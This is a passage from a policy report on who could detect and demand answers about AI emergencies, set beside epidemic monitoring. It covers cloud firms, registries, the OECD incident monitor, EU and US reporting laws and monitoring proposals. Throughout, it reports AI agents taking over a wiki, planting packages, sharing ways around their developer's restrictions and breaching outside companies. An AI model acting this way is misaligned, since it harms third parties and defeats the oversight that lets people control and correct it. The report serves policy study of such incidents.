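Quality control was looser than at ProMED because the volunteers had no equivalent of its moderators. Three of the six sets of findings that Reuters reviewed were posted on social media, where readers had to work out which ones came from careful matching and which from a suspicious username. False finds become more likely as the search gets more publicity, because a prankster who has read the published messages can easily imitate them. Matches that predate 4 September are therefore stronger evidence than later ones.

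The searchers' evidence is easier to check than a rumour about a hospital. Readers of ProMED in February 2003 could not examine patients in Guangzhou. The wiki researchers, however, put their data online with personal details removed, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours, so anyone who doubted the account could read the agents' messages.

ProMED's readers usually report an outbreak while people are still falling ill, so a warning can help to contain it. The volunteers, by contrast, mostly found activity that had ended months before. They might have caught the wiki agents while they were still editing if somebody had been watching the edit counts of old wikis in June, when the number on DSEWiki went from about two a year to nearly two thousand a day.

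## Who could watch for AI emergencies from outside

The volunteers who found the wiki agents were reading records about two months old, and nobody had asked them to look. Nuclear releases and epidemics, by contrast, are monitored routinely. European laboratories change their air filters every week whether or not anyone suspects a release, and when WHO asks a government about a rumour, the government has 24 hours to reply. Detecting an emergency from outside requires someone to notice a trace, check it, identify its source and demand an answer. Several kinds of organisation could do one or two of these jobs for AI emergencies, but few have taken them on deliberately.

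| Possible watcher | What it can see | Whom it depends on | Why it might stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and network companies | Accounts, payments and connections | Customers, including AI developers | Contracts, privacy law, fear of losing a big customer |
| Security firms | Attacks on clients, malicious files in public libraries | Clients | Confidentiality; clients rarely need to know whether AI was involved |
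| Package registries | Uploads and the accounts behind them | Sponsors and volunteers | Staff may take agents for ordinary spammers |
| Volunteer researchers | Public records | Their own free time, small grants | Little reason to, but they may never look |
| Incident databases | Published reports | Journalists, editors, grants | They have nothing to list until somebody reports it |
| National AI institutes | Models under test, sometimes a developer's records | Their government, and developers who grant access | Confidentiality, fear of losing access |
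| Rival states' intelligence services | Intercepted messages, stolen files, informers | Their government | Publishing could expose the source |

### Noticing the trace

Cloud companies are probably best placed to detect an escaped agent, because it needs computers to run on and usually an account to pay for them. But Bollinger and colleagues point out that these companies do not now watch for AI safety problems. They may also have financial reasons not to. Microsoft, whose Azure service carried much of the wiki agents' traffic, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company that reported a developer's runaway agents could lose a large customer and reduce the value of its investment in the developer.

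A package registry has less to lose. RubyGems announced the May attack within hours and had removed more than 500 packages by 13 May, according to the chronology by Kitts and colleagues. Agents then published five more packages in late May and 83 on 18 June, and the chronology lists no response to these. A registry's staff want to stop abuse, but they can overlook a few dozen odd packages much more easily than 2,000.

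The Hacker News reported on 13 May that the security firm Socket had found that the May packages used the registry to carry copied data, not to infect programmers' computers. Socket described the packages well but didn't identify who had sent them. Many of the package names contained "oai", but that meant little to anyone with no reason to suspect OpenAI.

### Checking and attributing it

Anyone with a copy of a public trace can check it, but outsiders need the developer's records to learn what an agent was trying to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent can use, and give them to investigators on request.

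In the RubyGems case, volunteers blamed OpenAI's agents on 11 September. Four days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was looking into it. By 18 September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents used the registry, but described their tasks as harmless and said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The volunteers had the packages and had attributed them correctly, but nobody outside OpenAI could test its description because only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

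A national AI institute can better check such a claim because its staff can read a model's logs and rerun its tests. The UK's AISI also has a good record of being open about itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) called AISI's account of its own July incident the most comprehensive of that summer's disclosures. But AISI tests unreleased models with the developers' agreement, and an institute that embarrassed a developer might get less access to its next model.

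A foreign intelligence service might learn of an emergency that no other outsider could detect, for example by intercepting messages between a developer's engineers. It would probably warn only its own government. If it did go public, many people would discount the accusation because it came from a rival. If the emergency was a theft of model weights, the service might have stolen them itself.

### Demanding an answer

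The closest counterpart to WHO is the European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's intrusions. It had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story.

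The process is slow. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the replies, nearly five months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Formal investigations might open that month or in January. Unlike WHO, however, the Commission can fine a company, by up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The AI Office may also lack authority over these cases, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, the Office cannot demand answers about the kind of work in which most of the known intrusions began.

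American legislators have had less success. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask about similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). Their letter had no legal force. More practically, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, since a company can delete logs long before anyone has the power to demand them.

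### Testing the OECD's news monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the nearest equivalent to GPHIN for AI. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and everything else. About ten a day are classed as incidents or hazards, though the page also gives an average of 30. Another model writes each entry's title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

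The monitor picked up the German wiki case within a day of the researchers publishing it on 4 September, but got its date badly wrong. On 5 September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* placed the start in "May 2023". The next day a second entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination*, placed the takeover in "spring 2024". The agents began in May 2026.

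The news stories probably mentioned May or spring without a year, and the model supplied the wrong one. The OECD uses o3-mini for this step, an OpenAI model released in early 2025, which would have no information about the current year unless an article mentioned it. The monitor generates its summaries when it adds an entry, and the method includes no later check, so a wrong date remains until somebody notices. It is unclear whether the OECD has corrected either entry. A chart of incidents over time that used the uncorrected entries would show agents taking over websites two or three years too early.

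The monitor also splits single incidents across several entries. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the wiki together with Hugging Face, and the Hugging Face intrusion has at least two more entries, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The last entry describes breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, and then adds that "no agents left OpenAI's network". Duplicates are likely because the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and tends to treat later ones as a new event, and the facts of the 2026 incidents emerged over months.

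Human editing seems to work better here. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists one incident, supported by three reports. It dates the incident to 24 May 2026, the day the agents first managed to write on the wiki.

But no database built on published reports could have found the wiki agents while they were active, because there was no article to scan for 103 days after 24 May. GPHIN can detect outbreaks early because patients, relatives and local reporters often write about an illness before a ministry does, but the wiki's moderator thought the agents' activity was just spam.

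A news monitor can also miss an event that journalists have covered. It retrieves only stories tagged with AI-related concepts. It would probably have skipped the May reports on RubyGems, because at that point nobody had publicly connected the packages with an AI developer. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. That would help a witness who suspects AI, but the wiki's moderator had no reason to submit anything.

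### Reporting laws and when their clocks start

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting rules in Europe and the United States. The EU code of practice in the table is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
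|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | The Act sets no starting point for makers of general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the company learns that its model was involved |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
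| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident |

Most of these duties apply only after somebody has suffered harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that every category of "serious incident" in the AI Act requires harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. California's provision on stolen model weights requires developers to report a theft only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, however dangerous the model is.

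The wiki takeover fits these categories poorly. The EU code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a wiki full of agents is not clearly either. California has one trigger that requires no harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The wiki agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, but the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could easily dispute.

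It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said "We have indeed received an incident report", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Reuters also took him to mean a report on the wiki, in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki, so Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. He would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so even if it did concern the wiki, outsiders cannot tell whether it came before or after the volunteers' findings.

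The Commission was clearer about RubyGems, confirming a week after the volunteers' post that it had received no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

OpenAI now also publishes some cases voluntarily. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also covered these cases. The framework includes behaviour that is only unexpected or concerning, so it covers more than laws that apply only after harm has occurred. But no regulator checks which cases OpenAI leaves out.

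### How a late start can reward not looking

Under the EU code, OpenAI's five days to report the Hugging Face breach would have begun around 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence. The agents had left a week earlier. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August, so a report that month could still have been on time. In both cases, the reporting period would have begun only after attribution, which had taken outsiders four months in the RubyGems case.

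Suppose two developers each have four undiscovered intrusions in their records. One searches its transcripts, finds and reports all four, and faces bad press, questions from regulators and possibly lawsuits. The other never searches, so it has nothing to report and may still meet its reporting deadlines. This is the problem of deliberate ignorance again, but here the law itself makes it safer not to search.

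The incentive has limits. Article 55 also requires companies to "keep track of" serious incidents, so a developer that never looked for them could be in breach. The code suggests reviewing news, social media and incident databases, but these mostly contain what outsiders have already noticed, whereas Anthropic's four cases were in its own transcripts. A company may also search because it fears that a victim will find the intrusion first. Anthropic searched its transcripts although no law required it to.

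US health privacy rules contain a partial remedy. They treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence, even if nobody there noticed. An AI law could copy this, although companies and regulators would argue about what diligence requires when a developer has hundreds of millions of transcripts. Lawmakers could also require regular searches and let inspectors repeat a sample of them. After the wiki findings, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the case proved the need for mandatory rules. Mandatory reporting alone would leave this incentive in place, because a developer could still avoid reports by not searching.

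### Proposals and the objections to them

Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international monitoring body that would belong to no single country. Several organisations would share the work, relying mainly on open sources and reaching private records through national AI institutes. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropists could fund it now, and they consider steady money from outside the AI industry the most valuable single reform. ProMED's struggle to raise about $1 million a year, even after SARS and COVID-19, supports their view on funding. A small permanent staff could watch for sudden activity on sites like the old wiki, but they would have no power to make a developer explain what they found.

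Another proposal is for cloud and network companies to share data with independent monitors. This raises a serious privacy concern, because records of who sends requests to an AI model can reveal a company's plans or a patient's illness. Developers would also object that their logs contain trade secrets about unreleased models. The AI Act obliges officials to protect such secrets, but a charity acting as a monitor would have no such duty unless it signed a contract.

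A narrower arrangement would avoid most of this. After an incident, the victim could publish the traces it found, such as account names and web addresses, and cloud companies could search their own records and report only the matches. This would have suited RubyGems and the wiki, where the agents behaved similarly. But it works only after someone has found a first case.

Searching for unknown emergencies would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company hosts a million agents, and its software wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them each day. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If ten agents escaped that year and the software caught them all, only about one alarm in 3,650 would be real. Staff would soon stop reading the alarms carefully. The software would have to be far more accurate, or watch a much smaller group, such as agents in cyber tests.

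With shared thresholds, governments would know which alarms deserve an international response. In a 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Gomez and colleagues have since drafted eight criteria. Three kinds of event would call for immediate international coordination even if no one had been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. Smaller incidents with the same cause would count together. This rule suits the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic and Meta, where similar faults let models attack real companies.

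When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. One of those three was a failure to pass on a credible warning about public safety, so the criteria may be poor at catching failures to disclose. The researchers also chose the cases on which they tested their own criteria. They acknowledge that a threshold is useless if it needs data that nobody holds.

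Protecting staff who speak out would help most with emergencies that leave no outside trace. Somani and colleagues recommend official channels and safeguards for developers' employees. California's SB 53 already protects some of them, but its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the wiki traffic might not qualify. Developers can fairly object that an employee may misread ordinary test results or reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. A confidential channel to a regulator with technical staff would reduce both risks, though employees would have to trust the regulator to act.

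Secrecy between rival states is the hardest objection to answer. A Chinese official could learn from an American developer's logs how capable the developer's next model is and how to attack it, and an American official could learn the same from a Chinese developer's logs. A government may also want to hide an emergency from its rival more than from anyone else. For example, if a foreign intelligence service had stolen a model's weights, it would learn from a public announcement that the theft had been noticed.

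Both sides are preparing separately for AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that official guidelines define four levels of severity. Governments could agree to warn each other about an escaped agent's methods and the addresses it uses without handing over the model's logs. This would be like sharing air-filter readings without opening the reactor to inspection. The government concerned would still have to choose to send the warning, just as Russia had to choose to keep transmitting data from its monitoring stations after the explosion at Nyonoksa.
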